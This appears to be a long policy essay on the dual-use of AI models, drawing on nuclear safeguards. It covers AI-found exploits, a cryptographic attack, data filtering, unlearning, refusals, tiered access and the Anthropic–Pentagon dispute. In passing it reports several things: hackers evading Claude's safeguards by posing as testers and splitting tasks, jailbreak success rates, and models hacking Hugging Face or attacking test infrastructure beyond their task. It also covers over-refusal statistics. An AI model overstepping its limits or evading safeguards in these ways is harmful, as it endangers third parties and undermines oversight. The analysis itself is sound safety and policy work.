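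Benchmarks agree partly because models improve over time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, whatever the reason for the improvement. The *ADELE technical blog* criticises these studies for using too narrow a range of tests to reveal how abilities are organised. It notes that one 2023 analysis found three factors and another found only one.

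A common factor also has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If it is deep, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are independent, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats the Claude exception as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, under which a developer could in principle skip the work on a coercive skill. However, the benchmarks that dominate Epoch AI's general factor cover science, programming, mathematics and games, so they cannot show whether skill at hacking or military planning would improve with the rest.

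### Hacking skill and programming skill

Computer security offers more direct evidence. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at it without specific training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the general improvements behind this skill made the model better at both patching software flaws and exploiting them.

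The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. A software company checking its own product and an intruder could both use the same set-up and request.

One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash a computer by sending a number that the system treated as both below one limit and above another. Those conditions contradict each other in ordinary arithmetic, but both can hold when numbers wrap around after 32 bits. Finding the flaw took close reading and arithmetic, which civilian programmers also need. The thousand runs that found it and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

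The improvement was sudden. The team gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI is less sure how good the model is at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from it.

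In *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, Millidge (2026) attributes the jump in this skill to specialised post-training on well-designed tasks rather than to general progress. Outsiders cannot verify this without Anthropic's training records. But the dispute has limited bearing on separating civilian from coercive uses, because software companies want models to find and repair bugs. Millidge also expects open-source developers to reproduce the methods, so one company's restraint would not keep the skill scarce for long.

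Other developers have found the same overlap. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI found that its general-purpose Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and at first gave only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber abilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, warns that strong coding ability may serve attack or defence, although it rates the model's overall cyber risk as only moderate. The developers of Beam went further and excluded exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from the training data. They then tested the model on 50 hacking challenges, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still rates its offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded".

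### Code-breaking in 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. Five months later, Anthropic published a serious attack on a proposed standard for digital signatures. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message, website or software update comes from its claimed source, so anyone who can forge one can pass off malicious software as genuine.

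The scheme, called HAWK, came from an international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that could withstand quantum computers. Nobody had deployed it, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

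HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the hidden relation between two descriptions of the same lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry, called a nontrivial automorphism, would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not established whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and used it to speed up the search for the secret key.

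For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At an assumed billion steps a second, recovering a key would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped the model organise its work.

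Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). This was an entirely civilian use of the model, since competitions like NIST's exist to expose weak designs before anyone depends on them. Someone who applied the same mathematics to a system already in service could read other people's messages or forge their signatures.

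That case arose within months. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The NSA both protects sensitive American government systems and breaks foreign codes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

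Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned before.

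The statement does not name the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this leaves the public to rely on rumours, and warns that a rushed replacement could take important systems out of service. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. Defenders want to know which algorithm is weak so that they can replace it first, but attackers can use the same information to decide where to look.

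The US government then faced the question of who may do such research. A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. They also said the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A right to see findings first would also give them to an agency whose work includes breaking codes, which would determine who holds the coercive capability without separating it from the defensive one.

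### Coercive use of commercial models

Until 2025, people misused language models mostly for support work such as writing deceptive emails, speeding up malware development, researching targets and translating, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But in November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, a few of which they broke into. The hackers had posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

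An intrusion can happen even when no one intends it. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The best records of influence operations come from the companies whose products the operators use. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, a total that also includes networks used for fraud and hacking. Its reports, including the one on the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, measure what operators produced much better than whether that material persuaded anyone.

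Militaries use AI models both openly, through government contracts, and quietly, through ordinary accounts. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Microsoft documented in 2024 that Forest Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, was using commercial language models to prepare its operations. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes this as evidence that AI had already entered the cyber side of the war in Ukraine.

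State surveillance is the least visible type of coercive use. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that users had ChatGPT debug code for a tool meant to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Companies can count only uses on their own servers, so such reports understate the coercive use of models that people run themselves.

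### How long conversion takes

Conversion time, the measure behind the IAEA's inspection schedule, gives very different results for AI.

| Starting point | Coercive result | Main requirement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel at 4.5 percent | One significant quantity of uranium at 90 percent | An enrichment plant of 5,000 SWU a year | 121 days |
| Used reactor fuel | Plutonium metal parts | A reprocessing plant | 1–3 months |
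| Claude Mythos Preview | A working exploit for a software flaw | An instruction | Overnight |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An attack on a signature scheme | $100,000 of computing and light supervision | 60 hours |

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked an AI model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. An outside customer would also have to get past Anthropic's filters. Retraining a model to remove its refusals or add specialist knowledge takes longer than typing an instruction, but it needs far less computing power than the original training.

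Other conversions are slower. A ministry that wants to sort its citizens' messages has to connect the model to its databases, check the results and train its staff. An army has to make the model work on classified networks with its own maps and reports. These steps can take weeks or months, but most of that time is spent on the surrounding system, and the model needs little or no change.

A state that turns reactor fuel into bomb material has less reactor fuel left, and the difference may appear in its accounts. But a company can use the same model weights for hospital paperwork and military planning at the same time without using them up, so inspectors who accounted for weights as they do for nuclear material would find nothing missing.

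### What a model needs before it can coerce anyone

The main objection to this comparison is that a model by itself coerces no one. Coercive uses also require things such as missiles, cameras, police files or officers, which governments could control while letting civilian models spread.

This argument is largely right for armed force. A model that can plan an air strike is of little use to a group without aircraft, bombs, trained crews and current intelligence about the target. Weapons are expensive, slow to build and often visible, and governments have long experience of controlling them. But these requirements protect only against people who can't meet them. The American agencies that use Claude already had the weapons and the staff, so a general-purpose model could add to their power without their acquiring anything else.

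Hacking needs much less. The attacker uses a computer and an internet connection to reach a network the victim already runs. Defenders can still repair flaws and watch for intruders. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a British government finding from March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than in the industrial controls. By June, Epoch AI had reported that a stronger version of the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

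Control of the strongest models also gives some protection, but that protection is weakening. A joint British and American assessment published in July 2026 tested models on another simulated attack. The open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest.

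Code-breaking requires intercepted messages as well as mathematics, and a spy agency may already have the messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later, according to Matishak and Martin. Replacing the encryption next year would not protect the information they have already collected.

Persuasion requires an audience, and social media companies partly control access to one because they can remove accounts and limit how far posts spread. This barrier is weak against a government that runs its own broadcasters or can order the platforms to comply.

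The complements argument is weakest when a state already holds the data. Suppose a ministry collects 10 million messages a day and wants to know which ones criticise the government. If a person needs ten seconds to read each message, the ministry needs about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts, or nearly 28,000 hours of work a day. If each message is 100 tokens long, a model that costs $1 per million tokens can read them all for $1,000 a day. The model would make mistakes, but a ministry that only wants a list of suspects may tolerate many errors.

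In this example the model replaces the thousands of willing readers that mass surveillance used to require, who could refuse, leak or fail to keep up. Expertise is also becoming less of a barrier. In the HAWK attack, for example, a supervisor who was not a lattice specialist obtained a result that specialists had missed. Privacy laws can still stop officials from gathering new records or joining separate databases, but they offer little protection from a ministry that already has the records and can ignore the courts.

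## Taking dangerous abilities out of a model or locking them

The scientists of 1946 wanted to denature fissile material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. AI developers have tried something similar. Some keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights or remove it later, while others leave the ability in the model and restrict who can use it.

### Filtering the training data

A model learns the details of a particular virus from a small share of its training text, so a developer can try to remove that text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by commercial standards.

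Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms that an AI model had picked out of scientific papers related to biological threats. About 92 percent of documents passed this search and went straight into the training data. A small language model could then classify the rest. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded everything the search had flagged, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in the final phase. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1 percent to the total needed for training.

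The team measured hazardous knowledge with biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public multiple-choice test from 2024. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but fairly harmless in itself. Some are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

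| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, then two-stage filter in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 percent | 35.4 percent | 34.0 percent |
| Hazardous biology, harder version | 36.3 percent | 24.4 percent | 26.8 percent |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 percent | 43.2 percent | 44.8 percent |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 percent | 55.5 percent | 57.9 percent |

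The filters barely affected general ability. On the harder version of the test, they cut hazardous-knowledge scores to about the level of guessing, but on the multiple-choice version, the filtered models still beat guessing by at least half as much as the unfiltered model did.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the original training text, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not a large amount. They expect an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost might stop an amateur, but a state weapons programme could afford it and would have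 its own biologists.

Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models did well because they lacked the facts but could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by storing sensitive knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. The dangerous part would then sit outside the model, much as a foreign supplier's enrichment plant sits outside the country that buys its fuel.

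Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The result suggests that developers can remove a whole field as well as a narrow set of facts. But hospitals and patients want models that know medicine, so a company that filtered it out of a real product would lose those customers.

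By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore have much better evidence about filtering in small research models than in the products people use.

### Unlearning and knowledge that developers can delete

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after training can't remove it by filtering the data without training the model again. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from the finished model. The 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark also introduced a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It adjusts the weights so that text on a hazardous subject scrambles the model's internal signals, while other text produces roughly the usual ones. The model then scores lower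 on the hazardous subject, but much of the knowledge remains in the weights, and later researchers repeatedly recovered knowledge that such methods had suppressed.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method that prepares for the deletion before training begins. It reserves a small set of weights for the hazardous subject, and the training algorithm treats each piece of text according to its label.

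| Label on the text | What the algorithm does | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Runs the whole network but blocks changes to R | H |
| Safe | Runs the network with H set to zero | R |
| None | Trains normally | H and R |

When training ends, the developer sets H to zero permanently. The rest of the network has already practised working without it.

The method is meant to work when labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* found 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Depending on how strictly developers filter, they either lose useful text or let hazardous text into the whole model. With masking, unlabelled hazardous text still tends to change H more than R, because H has already specialised in the subject.

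The team first tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the "hazardous" subject. When some of the Spanish text had no label, masking removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, but it left the model somewhat worse at English.

In a second test, the researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. For a given level of general performance, masking removed more of it than either of two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking slowed training on general knowledge by 6 percent. The researchers then measured how much biology text each model needed to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model.

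| Method | Text needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking was thus as durable as the stricter filter, and it let the developer keep the chemistry and medicine material. The evidence comes from a model 27 times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The test measured how well the model predicts biology text, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could help make a weapon.

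In 1946, denatured fuel had to come from plants that could also make bomb material. Masking has a similar drawback, because the developer has the complete model until it deletes H and can keep a copy. Shilov and colleagues designed the method to remove knowledge, but it would also let a developer release a restricted model to the public and give an unrestricted one to whoever it chose, without paying for a second training run.

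### Refusals and classifiers

Companies that sell access to their models can leave an ability in place and try to block its misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers check for signs of abuse, some by monitoring the model's internal activity. Other systems look for abuse afterwards so that the company can disrupt it.

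OpenAI tested the first layer with prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts got through would be

P = 1 − 0.915ⁿ

which passes one half at the eighth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers may catch what the model lets through. But the example shows why a company has to watch accounts as well as individual requests. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk.

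Classifiers face a different problem because most people who ask about security have good reasons. Suppose a company receives a million security requests a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would block 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

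Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security, but it did not estimate how often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security staff were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

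### Identity-checked access

A company can reduce these refusals by finding out who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May 2026. A user asked for a program that exploits a published software flaw, to check that a repair worked. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined or the system flagged the conversation. With trusted access, the same model wrote the program. When the user asked it to run the exploit against a live website, it declined, but a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

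OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Most of the ability was already present, but locked, in the model that ordinary customers were using.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much difference the lock makes. Daybreak, the company's access programme for security work, has two tiers, Blue and Red. The company gave its models advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or getting around a login check, and counted how many they completed.

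| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

The 98.5 percent in the top row is the rate of attacks stopped if an attacker sends these requests, and the rate of false refusals if a professional tester sends them. Since the wording is the same in both cases, a better classifier of requests could not improve one rate without worsening the other. GPT-5.6-Cyber removes nearly all the false refusals, but almost all the protection then depends on having approved the right people.

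By November 2026, OpenAI was offering three levels of access.

| Access | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing; all models keep their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and other organisations, with stronger checks | Fewer refusals on Astra and access to specialised security models |

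Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Users in either tier may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI announced its newest specialised model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and using it requires a further approval on top of Red. In September the company had planned to let Blue users apply Astra to advanced security work, but two months later only Red customers could use it with reduced refusals.

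OpenAI has also tried to bring in defenders who might not otherwise apply. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Ordinary customers may soon face identity checks too. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users to verify their identity, possibly by showing a government-issued document and, in some cases, taking a selfie.

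Checks like these would have made things harder for the hackers who posed as a security firm to use Claude in 2025. They are weaker against a government that can register a real firm and staff it with qualified people. The AI company sees the firm's documents and requests, but it usually cannot phone the owner of every network the firm says it has permission to test.

Approving the user does not make the model safe either. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a security test, with no malicious customer involved. OpenAI later simulated similar conditions by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. An approved customer who works with reduced safeguards therefore gains useful abilities but also takes on some risk of accidents.

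### Narrow knowledge and general skills

Filtering seems to work well on some kinds of dangerous content and badly on others. Researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because the fact comes from only a few documents. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anything people write. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the team's own experiments covered only biology.

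If the hypothesis is right, the best candidates for removal are details such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, which few documents contain and few customers need. Such knowledge is the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and keeping it out of a model could block one route to mass killing without much harm to civilian users.

Most coercive uses of AI depend on other abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, and Beam remained a competent attacker even without exploit collections and malware in its training data. A model can learn persuasion from advertisements, speeches, court judgments and novels, and planning from project reports, recipes and military history. No filter could find all the text that teaches a model to plan, and a model trained without that text would be of little use.

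Refusals and identity checks avoid this problem by leaving the skills in place, but they require someone to tell a coercive request from a civilian one. A telephone company might ask a model to sort a million messages by how angry the writers are with the company, and a ministry might ask for the same sorting by anger at the government. If both write "the organisation" instead, the two requests can be identical. A lock strict enough to block the ministry's request would also block the same request from customer service departments.

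Computer security is one of the easier cases, because a company like OpenAI can ask for evidence that the network's owner has authorised the work. Authorisation helps much less against state surveillance, because a ministry that reads its citizens' messages may be acting legally, and its staff can prove who they are. An identity check would confirm that the customer is a ministry, but someone would still have to decide whether to serve it.

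### Who controls the lock

With a closed model, the company that holds the weights makes that decision, and it also decides what its own staff can do. OpenAI has used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study widely used software and found more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. An intruder could use these flaws to gain greater control of a machine. The company said it was working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and repair flaws of this kind, as a responsible researcher would. But until the repairs reach users, OpenAI knows hundreds of ways to attack their computers, and filters and identity checks on its customers don't change that. Even training a model to refuse help with seizing power would restrain the company only if the company could not retrain it.

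Publishing the weights would end customers' dependence on the company, but people could then remove the safeguards. Filtering the training data lasts better because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than switch off a refusal. It gives open models some protection against misuse of biology, but almost none against surveillance or propaganda.

A government can also share in the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the first small group with full access to Astra's hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The program was for defensive work, but the US government also conducts its own hacking operations, so checking its identity gives little indication of how it will use what it learns.

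In June 2026 the government went further and helped choose the customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic had taken two new models offline that month to comply with an order blocking foreign nationals from using them. It then received permission to offer one, Mythos 5, to a small group of security and infrastructure companies. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said such government approval should not become the long-term default.

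## Separating uses of AI by contract, product and law

AI companies limit what approved customers can do with their models through usage policies, which are lists of forbidden uses that customers accept in their contracts. Some companies also make separate versions of their models for governments. Legislators have written different rules for different uses of AI.

### How developers loosened their bans on military use

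Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. By the end of the year it was working with the American arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Google promised in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. That December, its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for Pentagon staff.

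Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models forbade military use. Researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science built a military chatbot on an early version anyway, and Meta could do little about it because the researchers already had the weights. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on the chatbot, Meta opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors.

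Anthropic began making exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024, at first to let them analyse foreign intelligence. It still ruled out weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two remaining bans were on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

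In about two years, the main American developers went from refusing most military work to competing for it. They changed their policies on which customers and uses to accept, which they could do by editing a web page. None of their models had become easier to confine to civilian tasks.

### A separate model for the government

Since March 2025, Pentagon staff have used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partner companies. The district court contrasted it with the commercial Claude, which combines safety training, safeguards that can sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and a usage policy.

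Claude Gov has some of these protections in a weaker form. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block an answer. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two remaining bans.

Governments have practical reasons to want their own versions of AI models. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

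A government version of an AI model separates government customers from others, but those customers can still use it for both civilian and coercive purposes. An official with access to Claude Gov can use it to draft a budget and to plan a cyber attack. Claude Gov also has fewer technical barriers to coercive use than the version sold to the public, even though governments have the greatest means of coercion.

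### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon did not at first treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. While the limits were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

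Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

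Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic official's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

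Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

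Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses, its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also wrote that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

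An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identify the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

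The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
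|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation remains in force |

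In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, which Congress had passed out of concern about attacks on military networks. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

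Lin relied heavily on how officials had behaved. They had kept negotiating with Anthropic even though they called it hostile. In April, they had begun discussing how to work with the company on Claude Mythos Preview, which the National Security Agency was reportedly already using. Government lawyers had also backed away from Michael's claim that Anthropic could access a model in use on military systems. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the argument that the Pentagon could not trust this particular company.

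The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government.

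The majority's ruling depended on reading "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology industry association, explains. Under this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task, or forbids the task by contract, can be a supply-chain risk even if it means no harm. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

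Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the statute's other verbs include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

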